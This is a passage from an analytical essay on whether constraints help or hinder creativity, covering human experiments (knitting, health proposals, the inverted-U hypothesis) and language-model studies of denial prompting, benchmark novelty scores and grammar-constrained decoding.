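Most of these experiments lasted minutes. This could make constraints look more useful than they are, because people who keep going get past the obvious ideas without help. Haught-Tromp cites older studies in which people's later ideas were more uncommon than their earlier ones, but she replies that people often stop too soon because they underestimate what persistence will bring. If so, a constraint substitutes for persistence, and its advantage should shrink for any person or AI agent that keeps going.

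Moreau and Dahl's results on time suggest the opposite. They found that limited inputs encouraged more creative thinking only when people were not under much time pressure. It takes time to work out what to do with an awkward set of parts, and a designer in a hurry may use them to make a familiar toy. More time could therefore make a constraint more valuable, at least up to the length of a laboratory session.

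In the week-long knitting experiment in *Focus!*, 76 amateur knitters each made a scarf for a three-year-old girl, choosing yarn from either 6 or 12 colours. Two professional knitwear experts scored the scarves from 1 to 10. Experienced knitters averaged 7.67 when they chose from 6 colours and 5.56 when they chose from 12. The number of colours made no significant difference for inexperienced knitters.

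That large gap goes directly against the argument from variation. The 12 colours included all of the 6, so knitters with the wider choice could have made every scarf open to the others. Each knitter took 12 small skeins, which allows 6,188 combinations from 6 colours and 1,352,078 from 12. The experienced knitters with 12 colours reported struggling more with the number of possible designs (4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.00). Losing focus in this way probably requires some skill, since a beginner does not see most of the possibilities.

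The 6 colours were the shop's best sellers and perhaps looked better together, which may explain part of the result. A second experiment, in which experienced crafters designed a Christmas tree ornament, avoided this problem by giving each person in the restricted group 6 shapes drawn at random from a set of 20. The smaller choice again led to more creative work, but the crafters had only ten minutes. The scarves weren't really a long creative task either. They took about 11 hours each on average, but the knitters spent only a little over one of those hours on the design.

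## The view that it depends on how tight the constraint is and what it limits

On the third view, constraints can both help and harm. The experienced knitters did better with 6 colours than with 12, for example, but few people would expect them to do better still with one. There are two accounts of what makes the difference. On the first, creativity rises as a constraint tightens, reaches a peak and then falls, so someone designing a task should look for the right amount of constraint. On the second, whether a constraint helps or harms depends on what it limits, even at the same tightness, so the designer should ask what each constraint rules out.

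### Why creativity might rise and then fall

Acar and colleagues proposed the inverted U partly to explain why the studies in their review disagree. If the relation has that shape, researchers who compare no limits with mild ones will find a benefit, and those who compare mild limits with severe ones will find harm. Researchers who compare two points at the same height on either side of the peak will find no difference.

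The review explains why moderate constraints work best, and its reasons differ for each group of constraints. For input constraints, it points to motivation and thinking. Managers with plenty of spare money and staff become complacent. A moderate shortage makes the task look like a challenge and leads people to combine what they have in new ways, as entrepreneurs without outside funding often do. In a severe shortage, people avoid risks, feel that they have lost control and lack the resources to experiment.

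Process constraints work mainly by changing how people interact. Rules for a meeting or a project help colleagues share knowledge and worry less about criticism. Goncalo and colleagues found that a norm of political correctness led to more creative ideas because it made people less uncertain about how to deal with one another. But too many rules prevent the chance conversations that lead to ideas, and weaken motivation.

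According to the review, a moderate output constraint increases useful novelty because it blocks the path of least resistance, which is to settle for the most obvious solution. A very strict specification reduces novelty because it leaves few elements to combine, as the argument from variation holds.

The evidence that a moderate level of constraint is best for creativity and innovation is uneven. For input constraints, it includes several studies of firms and employees. Nohria and Gulati (1996) found that innovation was highest at a middle level of spare resources, and Baer and Oldham (2006) found a similar pattern for time pressure and employees' creativity. For output constraints, the review by Acar and colleagues cites only two sets of qualitative case studies, one of engineering designers and one of research teams. The case for process constraints is hard to apply to an agent that works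 alone, because the agent has no colleagues to coordinate with and Acar and colleagues found no evidence on how process constraints affect thinking itself.

### One task at four levels of tightness

Joyce (2009), in *The Blank Page*, tested the curve directly by fixing four levels of constraint in advance. She gave students at Berkeley 40 minutes to research and write a proposal for a new health product. The loosest prompt let them address any health issue. Other students had to choose from five issues (drug abuse, fitness, nutrition, preventing illness and stress) or from three of those five, and the tightest prompt assigned a single issue. Five judges, who did not know the hypotheses or which prompt each student had received, rated the 239 proposals. The students rated their own interest in the task on five-point scales.

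| Prompt | Creativity of proposals | Students' interest |
|---|---|---|
| Any health issue | 3.39 | 2.03 |
| Choice of five issues | 3.73 | 2.04 |
| Choice of three issues | 3.92 | 1.74 |
| One assigned issue | 3.36 | 1.77 |

The fall from 3.92 to 3.36 is about half a standard deviation and nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Studies that tested only two of these prompts could easily have disagreed. Testing the first and third would have suggested that constraints help, testing the last two would have suggested that they harm, and testing the loosest and tightest would have found no effect.

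Students' interest did not explain the curve. It tended to be higher with the looser prompts, but it did not predict how creative their proposals were. Joyce also found that a tighter prompt did not change how students divided the 40 minutes, so it did not free up time for developing ideas. Both results make it a little more plausible that the curve could apply to a searcher without feelings.

But the four prompts differ in more than tightness. The step from "any health issue" to five issues also gives students a list of suggestions. The step from three issues to one removes their choice, so they can no longer pick an issue that suits an idea they already have. Both turns that form the hill therefore coincide with a change in the kind of constraint. Only the step from five issues to three changes tightness alone, and that rise of 0.19 could easily be chance.

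Joyce also limited only the problem. Every student's product had to cost no more than $10 to make, but within that limit, a student who had to write about stress could still propose any product. Her results are therefore weak evidence about limits on the solution itself.

### Why "not too tight" is not a prediction

A constraint that permits only one answer leaves no room for novelty, so if tightening a constraint increases novelty at first, it must eventually reduce it. The advice to avoid constraints that are "too tight" doesn't identify where novelty peaks, which is the useful thing to know. A supporter of the theory can call the same strict limits too tight if a project fails and moderate if it succeeds. No result can count against the theory unless someone measures tightness beforehand and predicts the result at that level.

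It is hard to measure how tightly constrained a person is. *Balancing Constraints and the Sweet Spot as Coming Topics for Creativity Research* (Onarheim and Biskjaer, 2017) uses "constrainedness" for the total intensity of the constraints a person experiences at a given moment, and "sweet spot" for the level that best supports creative performance. It compares someone who has a week to write a Valentine's poem with someone on the subway who has 30 minutes, no paper and a partner who would like a haiku. The second writer is more constrained, but a deadline and a verse form have no common unit, and Onarheim and Biskjaer accept that no objective measure exists. They also define the sweet spot by its good results, so it can't explain those results.

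Kelsey Medeiros, a creativity researcher, argues that her field has focused too much on finding a direct effect of constraints and should study how people perceive them. Acar and colleagues similarly expect a constraint to start doing harm at a lower level of tightness when people see it as an attempt to control them than when they see it as a challenge. This is plausible, but if that level can shift, the theory can be made to fit almost any result after the fact.

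A constraint's tightness is easier to measure with a language model, because an experimenter can run the model 100 times without the constraint and count the answers the constraint would forbid. The share of forbidden answers estimates 1 − Z in the filter formula. In the web page example, the ban on caching would forbid 80% of the answers, and the company could find this out before running the agent under the ban.

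### The same tightness can have opposite effects

Even a good measure of tightness would not be enough to predict how a constraint affects novelty. If the company required caching instead of forbidding it, the rule would exclude only 20% of the agent's usual answers, making it much looser than the ban by this measure. But it would exclude the rare, better solution, which the ban makes five times as likely.

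*Sources of Embodied Creativity* describes an experiment with people doing contact improvisation, a dance that partners make up together while moving in physical contact. Some dancers had to keep their pelvises close together, and others had to keep them apart. Those who stayed close were less creative than dancers without instructions, and those who stayed apart were more creative. Both instructions limited the distance between two bodies. But staying apart is unusual in this kind of dance, so that instruction ruled out much of what the dancers would normally have done, while the instruction to stay close kept them close to their usual movements.

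*(Re)thinking outside the box* (Damadzic, Winchester and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of research on constraints and creative performance. A meta-analysis can show whether the kind of constraint matters if it averages the results for each kind separately, since a single overall average mixes them together.

A positive overall average would count against the view that constraints generally suppress creativity, but it wouldn't justify adding a constraint to a particular task. If half of all constraints raised creativity by 0.5 standard deviations and the other half lowered it by 0.3, the average would be a gain of 0.1, which is not the effect of either half. The average also depends on which constraints researchers chose to study. Constraints that psychologists design to stimulate creativity are not a random sample of the limits people meet at work.

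The design of the pooled studies matters too. When researchers assign the constraint in an experiment, a difference in creativity is probably its effect. Surveys are weaker evidence of an effect, because managers may have given more freedom to people who were already creative, or imposed more rules on projects that were already in trouble.

### How a positive average can hide a downturn

A positive average is also compatible with an inverted U if most studies tested mild constraints. The table below uses an invented curve. Tightness runs from 0 to 10, and the effect is the change in creativity, in standard deviations, compared with no constraint. The other columns show three ways 100 studies might be spread along the curve.

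| Tightness | Effect | Mostly mild | Evenly spread | Mostly tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.24 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | +0.32 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.24 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | −0.40 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| **Average effect** | | **+0.23** | **+0.08** | **−0.15** |

The same curve can produce an average that is clearly positive, close to zero or negative. A positive average is equally compatible with a curve that never turns down, or with a mixture of helpful and harmful kinds of constraint that share no common curve. Pooling studies that each compare one constraint with none can't easily separate these possibilities, because one researcher's tight constraint may be mild by another's standards.

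To show a real downturn, an experimenter would have to vary one constraint on one task, over several levels chosen in advance, some of them well beyond the expected peak. Creativity would then have to fall significantly between the peak and the tightest level. A curved line fitting the data better than a straight one would not be enough, because a benefit that rises and then levels off also produces a curve. The levels should differ only in tightness. An experimenter could improve Joyce's design by giving every student 20, 10, 5, 3 or 2 issues to choose from, drawn at random from the same long list, so that everyone has both a list and a choice.

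### Who benefits from more freedom

In Chua and Iyengar's experiments, a wider choice of materials or themes helped only people who had some experience and had also been told to be creative. Experienced gift wrappers who were simply told to do their best scored 4.95 with the wider choice and 5.44 with the narrower one, though this difference could be chance. Chua and Iyengar argue that people who only want a solution that works have no reason to explore the extra possibilities. Many AI agents are likewise told to complete a task rather than to find an unusual way of doing it.

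Students in these experiments did not need much experience to be classed as experienced. They rated their own experience on two questions, and Chua and Iyengar split them at the median. In the advertising experiment the average rating was 2.05 out of 5, so the experienced half had only some experience, and few were anything like professionals.

*Is task autonomy beneficial for creativity?* similarly reports that, in a study of 148 people, freedom over how to do the task reduced creativity among those with no relevant experience. Acar and colleagues also expect constraints to help most when people are poor at searching for solutions, although they knew of no study that tested this directly.

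In the knitting and craft experiments in *Focus! Creative Success Is Enjoyed Through Restricted Choice*, by contrast, it was the experienced people who benefited from having fewer options. Acar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that more materials foster creativity, but the experiments found the opposite.

Experience clearly changes how people respond to constraints, but the evidence doesn't settle in which direction. Chua and Iyengar's experienced wrappers did better with 10 kinds of paper and ribbon than with 4, while the experienced knitters did worse with 12 colours than with 6. An inverted U could reconcile these results, since the peak for experienced people may be somewhere in between. But nobody predicted that peak beforehand, and the two studies varied different materials, so their numbers of options aren't directly comparable.

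### When to impose a constraint

Medeiros, Partlow and Mumford (2014) distinguished fundamental, thematic, information and resource constraints in project work. According to Acar and colleagues, the first three limit things such as the customers, marketing channels and strategic goals, while resource constraints limit the means. A later experiment, *Timing is everything* (2018), had about 300 undergraduates develop a restaurant and varied the type, number and timing of the constraints. Constraints improved the final proposals when students received them before working out what problem they were solving. Constraints also helped students evaluate ideas.

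Joyce suggests that constraints might help people evaluate ideas, because people who have no criteria for choosing tend to fall back on what others would find normal and so reject original ideas. A constraint gives them a different basis for choosing, but if the criteria are too strict, they may aim only to meet the minimum. The effect of constraints on which ideas people choose could matter as much as any effect on the ideas themselves, since the narrow topic in Rietzschel's experiment did not lead students to select more original ideas.

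In *The Balancing Act*, a thesis on adding and removing constraints while people generate ideas, participants designed a marketing campaign for a college football programme and received constraints at several points. Early constraints seemed to help here too, and being overly constrained seemed to hinder participants. The second finding has the weakness already described unless "overly" refers to a level fixed in advance.

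A constraint may also improve later work by making feedback clearer. *How creative versus technical constraints affect individual learning* (2023) argues this about an online community where designers submit work repeatedly. Audiences judge both how well a design is executed and whether they like its subject, so a designer can't tell which one caused a low rating. If the brief fixes the subject, the rating reflects execution more closely, and the designer should improve faster. An agent that revises its work after each score might benefit in the same way. Experiments that collect only one answer from each participant would miss this benefit.

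Tromp tries to bring these differences into one model. She separates constraints that exclude from those that focus, limits on search time from limits on the space searched, and limits on a single concept from limits on a whole category. In the web page example, a ban on one caching tool would limit a concept, while a ban on storing finished copies in any form would limit a category. Constraints can also be fixed, flexible or "faux-fixed", which apparently means they only look unchangeable. People also differ in their expertise, in how concepts are linked in their memory, and in whether they want the most creative solution or one that is good enough.

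*Does Thinking in Opposites in Order to Think Differently Improve Creativity?* describes her model as a cycle in which people explore which constraints to work with and then exploit them. The balance between exploring and exploiting depends on the person and on whether the task has one answer or many.

The model makes testable predictions when researchers classify the constraints before seeing the results. For example, it implies that banning one concept will often lead people to a close substitute in the same category, while banning the whole category will push them further away. Experimenters can check this by measuring how far the new answers are from the forbidden one. Tromp's broader claim, that creativity comes from the successful use of constraints, is much harder to test, because if "successful" means only that the result was creative, no uncreative result can contradict it.

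### Predictions for any searcher

The rise and fall can occur without complacency, boredom or any other feeling. In the web page example, the company can ban caching alone. It can also ban most of the minor fixes, which would make the better solution a quarter of what remains. But each extra rule could accidentally exclude the better solution, since the company doesn't know what that solution is. The table uses an assumed 90% chance that the better solution is still allowed when only caching is banned, and an assumed 40% chance under the tighter rules.

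| | No ban | Caching banned | Most minor fixes banned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the better solution is still allowed | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Chance per attempt, if it is allowed | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Found within 1 attempt | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Found within 20 attempts | 18% | 58% | 40% |
| Found within 1,000 attempts | almost 100% | 90% | 40% |

In this model, tightening the constraints always helps an agent with one attempt, helps up to a point and then hurts with 20 attempts (an inverted U), and always hurts with 1,000. All three views can therefore be right about the same constraints, for agents with different budgets. The best level of tightness should fall as the number of attempts grows.

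It should also fall when the company knows less about where good solutions lie, because its rules are more likely to exclude one. This may be part of why Acar and colleagues expect constraints to start doing harm sooner in radical projects than in incremental ones. If the company knew enough for its tightest rules to have an 80% chance of allowing the better solution, the chance of finding it within 20 attempts under those rules would be about 80%, and the curve would not turn down over this range.

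The effect of a constraint should also depend on which others are already in place. Acar and colleagues suggest that a strict deadline could help a team with plenty of money but harm one with a tight budget. By the same reasoning, an extra rule might help an agent that has few limits but hurt one that already has a fixed workflow, a short list of tools and a strict output format. An experimenter who tests each limit separately could miss this.

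The prediction about what a constraint limits is easier to test than any of these. Two constraints that exclude the same share of a searcher's usual answers should have opposite effects on how often the searcher finds a useful and unfamiliar solution if one removes the default answer and the other removes the alternatives to it. If their effects were the same, that would favor the account based on how tight a constraint is over the account based on what it limits.

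## Does forbidding the usual answer make language models more inventive?

If tight constraints suppress useful novelty, forbidding a model's usual method should mostly produce failures, because the model loses a tool that works. If constraints channel invention, the model should find good solutions it would otherwise have missed. If the effect depends on how many constraints there are and what they forbid, the first ban or two should help and later ones should harm, and banning the default answer should help more than banning something the model seldom uses.

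### What carries over from people to models

Amabile explains the harm that control does mainly by loss of interest, which has no established counterpart in a language model. The counterpart to the path of least resistance is the default answer, which a model produces first because training made it the most probable text.

A person who keeps trying gets past the obvious ideas partly because she remembers having had them. Separate runs of a model share no memory, so the twentieth run is as likely to give the default answer as the first. Forbidding that answer can compensate for the lack of memory. A ban should matter less when the model writes all its ideas in one long answer, because its earlier ideas are then in its context.

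Models may also break a ban, as the model in Rana's experiment often did. An experiment on bans therefore has to check both whether the model followed the ban and whether its answer worked.

### Prompts meant to break fixation

In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that help designers escape fixation also work on models. They wrote 81 short briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. Each brief had a plain version and six versions with an added adjective that was traditional, atypical or surprising for the subject. Five models received these briefs with 25 prompts. Two prompts just asked for ideas, and 19 followed established methods such as brainstorming. The other four, written for AI, used simple rules to keep the model from giving its easiest answers. In one of these, the model lists ideas, sorts them into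 categories and then has to propose ideas that fit none of those categories.

Software converted each idea into a list of numbers, so that ideas with similar meanings lay close together. Novelty was an idea's distance from the ideas that the plain briefs and prompts produced. Rarity was its distance from everything the same model proposed for that task. Diversity was the average distance between ideas.

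Simple prompts could make the ideas more original. Surprising keywords raised novelty and rarity but lowered diversity, probably because one odd word steers all of a model's ideas toward the same theme. The differences between models also show that ideas can be novel without being diverse, since Qwen3-30B had the highest novelty of the five (0.509) and the lowest diversity (0.403).

Some of the gain from surprising keywords may come from the keyword itself, as with the frog in Haught-Tromp's birthday rhymes. Carichon and colleagues didn't score usefulness, and they warn that their measures cover only whether a model produces different ideas. Their results are good evidence that a prompt can move a model away from its usual answers, but they don't show that the new ideas would work.

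### Denial prompting, step by step

Programs are easier to judge than design ideas, because tests can show whether they work. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, used programming problems to introduce denial prompting, which forbids a technique that the model has just used. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a program to solve the problem.
2. GPT-4 reads the program afresh, without the earlier conversation, and lists the techniques in it. It chooses from 34 options, such as "for loop", "recursion" and "sorting".
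3. The procedure picks one of those techniques at random, skipping any that it has already banned, and adds a ban on it to the problem statement.
4. GPT-4 solves the problem again under all the bans so far, with its earlier attempts in view, and the cycle repeats until there are up to five bans.

Lu and colleagues applied this procedure to 199 problems at the easiest level of Codeforces, a programming competition site. The resulting dataset, NeoCoder, contains the problems and their lists of bans. Only 97 problems reached five bans, because the procedure sometimes found no further technique to forbid. Other models then get the same lists, so the bans target the techniques GPT-4 tends to use rather than the ones those models tend to use.

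In one of the problems, the program receives a list of 2n whole numbers and must pair them into the coordinates of n points on a plane, using each number once. The goal is to minimize the length of the shortest route through all the points, measured along the grid. The standard method is to sort the numbers, then use the smaller half as x-coordinates and the larger half as y-coordinates, both in sorted order. For the numbers 1, 3, 8 and 9, this gives the points (1, 8) and (3, 9), which are 3 apart. Pairing the numbers as (1, 3) and (8, 9) would put the points 13 apart.

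The bans on this problem were, in order, for loops, if statements, while loops, sorting and tuples (fixed groups of values). The first three mostly affect how a programmer writes the solution. Python has built-in commands that process a whole list at once, so the program can still sort the numbers and split them in half. Only the ban on sorting affects the method, and even then the program can get the same order from a heap, a structure that returns the smallest remaining number each time. The ban on tuples only changes how the program stores the points. The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of how tightly they constrain the solution.

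Each program receives two scores. T is the set of techniques the program uses, C is the set of banned techniques, and H is the set of techniques used in at least one of 30 correct human solutions to the same problem.

correctness = 1 if the program passes every test and uses nothing in C, otherwise 0

novelty = |T \ H| / |T|

The novelty score is the share of a program's techniques that none of the human solvers used. If a program uses a heap, a set and a greedy algorithm, and only the heap is missing from the human solutions, it scores 1/3. The joint score, NeoGauge, multiplies correctness by novelty, so a program that fails a test or uses a banned technique gets zero. All three scores are averaged over the problems.

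Heaps are a standard tool that programmers have used for decades. They are scored as "new" here only because none of 30 people had used one on this problem.

### What happens as bans accumulate

The GPT-4 results are dated, since the model is from late 2023 and solved only 16% of these easy problems with no bans. But the results include separate correctness and novelty scores for every number of bans, which are needed to test for a peak. The last column below is the joint score divided by correctness, which gives the average novelty of the programs that worked and obeyed the bans.

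| Bans | Kept to the bans | Correctness | Novelty, all programs | Joint score | Novelty, working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 16.2% | 4.5% | 1.0% | about 6% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 8.1% | 11.9% | 1.4% | about 17% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 3.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% | about 25% |
| 3 | 33.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 0.5% | about 31% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | none worked |
| 5 | 14.4% | 0% | 15.3% | 0% | none worked |

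The joint score peaks at one ban, which is consistent with an inverted U, but the rise could easily be chance. With 199 problems, going from 1.0% to 1.4% is less than one extra working program made entirely of new techniques. The later fall is much more certain. The number of programs that worked and kept to the bans fell from about 32 to 16, 7, 3 and then none.

The last column seems to give more support to the view that constraints channel invention, because the programs that still worked were further from human habits. By the third ban, though, that figure is based on about three programs. A ban can also raise the novelty score without adding anything new. For example, a program that uses a for loop, sorting and a heap scores 1/3 if only the heap is new. Replacing the loop with a built-in command that isn't on the list of techniques raises the score to 1/2.

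Many programs failed because they used a forbidden technique. With five bans, about six in seven used at least one. Some of the problems may also have had hardly any sensible solutions left. Lu and colleagues checked the human solutions against the bans, and almost none complied when there were more than three. But the people who wrote those solutions had never seen the bans, so this doesn't show what they could have done under them.

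More search did little to help. When Lu and colleagues gave a small model, CodeGemma-7B, a method that explores many partial programs, its joint score rose by 0.82 percentage points with no bans, by about 0.1 points with one or two, and not at all with three or more.

### Later results

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 newer models on NeoCoder. Under five bans, 14 of them solved nothing and the other three each solved about one of the 97 problems (the usual non-zero correctness score was 0.0103). Yet five models, including GPT-4.1, received the maximum novelty score of 1.0. Hou and colleagues explain that nonsense would also score perfectly, since a program that doesn't work can easily lack the techniques that working programs share. The paper's discussion describes these as scores without bans, but the table is labelled as five bans and the numbers fit that label.

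A novelty score that includes failed programs therefore can't show that bans make a model inventive. The same problem affects *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, December 2025). The study tested three methods of reducing hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things, on NeoCoder and a set of story-writing tasks with up to 39 constraints.

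In one method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft and then revises it. This raised novelty on NeoCoder for most models, by up to about 12.5% for the smallest. A second method, which subtracts an early layer's predictions from those of the last layer, slightly reduced novelty. A third, which gives the model retrieved documents, made little difference. None of the methods changed correctness much at any number of bans.

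The results suggest that answers can sometimes become more novel without becoming less correct. But the gains are relative, so a novelty score of 12% that rises by 12.5% only reaches 13.5%. Banerjee and colleagues also report changes from each model's baseline rather than the scores themselves, so their results can't show whether useful novelty peaks at some number of bans.

Problems with many bans may have no solution. To guard against this, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, add a ban only after a model has solved the problem under the existing bans, and stop when the model fails after a few attempts. Each of the 551 problems in this part of their test should therefore have at least one solution that obeys the bans, though human checkers found faults in about a tenth of the problems they sampled from the whole benchmark. The novelty score is the distance between the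 model's program and a solution to the same problem without bans, so it directly measures departure from a default. The creativity score is novelty multiplied by correctness.

The strongest model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60% of the problems. The results for two weaker models say more about where the novelty came from:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 23.5% | 4.1% |
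| Average novelty, all programs | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Average novelty, working programs | about 0.72 | about 0.36 |

The last row is again the combined score divided by the share solved. Gemini's working programs were further from the default than its failures, as defenders of constraints would hope, while Qwen's were closer. This hints that a more capable model can respond to a ban with a different solution that works, but the comparison covers only two models.

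A reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it answers, also helped on these problems. This makes sense, because a model that reasons first can try an approach, notice that it breaks a ban and look for another. The mode did almost nothing in another part of the test, where models had to combine ideas from two fields.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models solved more problems, but their programs were no more novel and sometimes less so. If larger models put more probability on a default answer, banning it would shift more probability to other answers and could help them more. Wang and colleagues' main scores pool problems with different numbers of bans, so they don't show whether novelty peaks at some number of bans.

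### When an extra requirement makes success easier

Requirements can remove options, as bans do, but they can also help a model work out where to look. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for molecules with properties such as being drug-like, easy to make or able to pass from the blood into the brain. Software calculated or predicted whether each molecule had the requested properties. Adding requirements could increase the share of molecules that met every requirement in the prompt.

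Adding requirement B to requirement A can raise the success rate only if it changes what the model writes. The molecules that meet both requirements are a subset of those that meet A, so if B only filtered the same output, the success rate would fall or stay level.

When a language model designs molecules, it can meet two requirements together more often than it meets one alone, because chemical properties depend on one another. Small molecules that dissolve fairly well in fat and have few polar groups tend to score well as drug-like and to enter the brain more easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a model's molecules are drug-like when the prompt asks only for that. If the prompt also asks for molecules that can enter the brain, the model writes smaller and less polar ones. Now 85% are drug-like, and 90% of those can also enter the brain, so about 77% meet both requirements.

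Requirements that conflict would have the opposite effect. A molecule that dissolves far better in water than in fat usually enters the brain poorly, so requiring both properties leaves few good candidates. A count of requirements would not capture this difference, just as the count of bans in NeoCoder does not.

A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more invention, because compatible requirements may lead the model to produce a familiar kind of molecule. Across the tasks that Tao and colleagues analysed, success had a strong negative correlation with novelty (−0.70), the share of molecules that weren't duplicates (−0.81) and structural diversity (−0.72). When asked for molecules that bind to particular proteins, the models produced a wide variety, but almost none succeeded.

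They also counted the molecules that met the requirements, were absent from a reference collection and did not repeat another in the batch. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 56% on this measure and the 70-billion version only 21%, although the larger model met the requirements more often. This measure is much better evidence of useful novelty than variety alone. But the reference collection is built mainly on about 250,000 molecules, a tiny fraction of what chemists could make, so a trivial change to a known molecule may count as new.

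### New, but possibly worse

The studies differ in whether they measured worth as well as difference, and in what they compared each answer with.

| Study | Difference from what? | Measure of worth |
|---|---|---|
| Carichon and colleagues | Ideas from plain briefs and prompts | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Techniques in 30 human solutions | Passes tests and keeps to bans, combined with novelty |
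| Hou and colleagues, on NeoCoder | Techniques in 30 human solutions | The same, but scored separately from novelty |
| Banerjee and colleagues, on NeoCoder | Techniques in 30 human solutions | The same, but scored separately from novelty |
| Wang and colleagues | A solution without the bans | Passes tests, combined with novelty |
| Tao and colleagues | Known molecules and others in the batch | Valid and meets the requirements, combined with novelty |

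Even the combined scores measure a solution's value only as pass or fail. They don't measure whether the solution produced under the constraint is slower, more fragile or harder to maintain than the one it replaced. Two examples that Wang and colleagues present as creative successes show why this matters.

In the first, a program must find how many hamburgers a cook can make with a given recipe, stock of ingredients, prices and budget. The usual program uses binary search, which tests a number in the middle of the possible range, discards half the range and repeats. It needs about 44 tests to search ten trillion possibilities. When binary search was forbidden, a model wrote a program that starts from an estimate meant to be too high and steps down, first by a trillion at a time and finally by one, until the budget covers the cost.

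This is a different method, but the program as printed gives wrong answers. Its starting estimate is the number of hamburgers the cook can make without shopping, plus how many more the budget would cover if the cook had to buy every ingredient. The estimate ignores leftover ingredients, so it is often too low and never too high.

Suppose each hamburger needs one bread, one sausage and one cheese, each of which costs 1. The cook has 10 breads, no sausages or cheeses, and a budget of 20. Buying 10 sausages and 10 cheeses would make 10 hamburgers. The program starts at 6 (20 divided by 3, rounded down), finds that the budget covers 6, and returns that without running its new search procedure. If the program passed the benchmark's tests, they must have missed cases like this one.

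The second example is a program that prints a Fahrenheit-to-Celsius table. The task banned loops, the standard formula and Python's usual tools for formatting text. The model replaced the fraction 5/9 with 1/3 + 2/9 and printed each row using a function that calls itself. The arithmetic is equivalent, but Python normally stops a program after about 1,000 nested calls, so a long table will crash this one unless it raises that limit. A loop would avoid the problem. The program is novel compared with the usual answer, but nobody who was free to use a loop would prefer it.

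To find out whether a ban produces better solutions, an experimenter would have to compare the solution found under the ban with the model's usual one on a measure that matters to the user, such as speed or cost. The unrestricted model should also get as many attempts as the restricted one, counting those used to discover what to ban. In the web page example, the company could forbid caching while the agent searches, then test the agent's best solution against caching. If caching still gives the faster page, the company can use it.

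## Does a required output format make answers worse?

If tight constraints suppress useful novelty, a required format should make answers worse, because the model has to satisfy the format and solve the problem at once. If constraints channel it, a format might improve answers by breaking a bad habit, such as answering before working the problem out. If the effect depends on what the constraint limits, a format that governs only how the answer looks should do little harm, while one that also limits the reasoning or the available actions should do more.

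The format tax is the loss in accuracy or quality when a model must answer in a required format instead of freely. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from questions with one right answer, which test accuracy rather than novelty. The results are still relevant to novelty because a model that reasons badly is less likely to make an unfamiliar solution work.

### How software enforces a format

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, but the model may not comply. Constrained decoding enforces the format. At each step of generation, it blocks every token that would break the format. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the dominant technology for structured output.

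Suppose a program needs to know whether 91 is prime, and can read only `{"prime": true}` or `{"prime": false}`. Constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text. This one permits just two.
2. Before each new token, a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that could still lead to a permitted text, as *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes. At the start, only an opening brace qualifies.
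3. The software masks all the other tokens, which means setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token. This division is called renormalisation. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until the text is complete.

At any single step, this is the filter formula applied to tokens, so the permitted ones keep their relative odds.

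### Valid answers in the wrong proportions

The proportions can change a great deal over several steps. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that the parser checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one.

Suppose a model starts its output with "a" 90% of the time, and only 1% of those outputs end up valid. It starts with "b" the other 10% of the time, and 90% of those end up valid. For simplicity, each opening has just one valid ending.

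| | Starts with "a" | Starts with "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses this opening | 90% | 10% |
| Model then finishes validly | 1% | 90% |
| Valid answers, as a share of all free answers | 0.9% | 9% |
| Share under exact conditioning | about 9% | about 91% |
| Share under masking | 90% | 10% |

Exact conditioning keeps the model's valid answers in their original proportions, as the filter formula does. Valid answers make up 9.9% of the total, and valid answers starting with "b" make up 9%, so under exact conditioning about 91% of answers start with "b". Masking allows both openings, since either can lead to a valid answer, so the model still starts with "a" 90% of the time. The mask then forces an ending that the model would almost never have produced after "a".

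This can happen in ordinary settings, such as when the format permits only a single whole number. A model may assign a high probability to the digit 1 as its first token because it is starting a numbered list. Masking allows the 1 but blocks the full stop that should follow, so the final answer may be "1" even though the digit was only a list marker.

The formulas show where the difference comes from. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every valid answer by the same number, Z. Masking divides it by a product of numbers, one for each step:

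p_mask(y) = p(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Here Z_t is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, given the text so far, and T is the number of steps. In the example, Z₁ is 1 because the mask blocks nothing at the first step. Z₂ is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b". Masking therefore makes the valid "a" answer 100 times as likely and the valid "b" answer 1.1 times as likely. Exact conditioning would make both about ten times as likely.

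Masking can also favour a rare answer. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers a model that writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, under a rule that a string starting with 0 must contain only 0s. That leaves 17 valid strings, one starting with 0 and 16 starting with 1. Each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/32. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a change in the model's own probabilities, though it comes entirely from the structure of the grammar.

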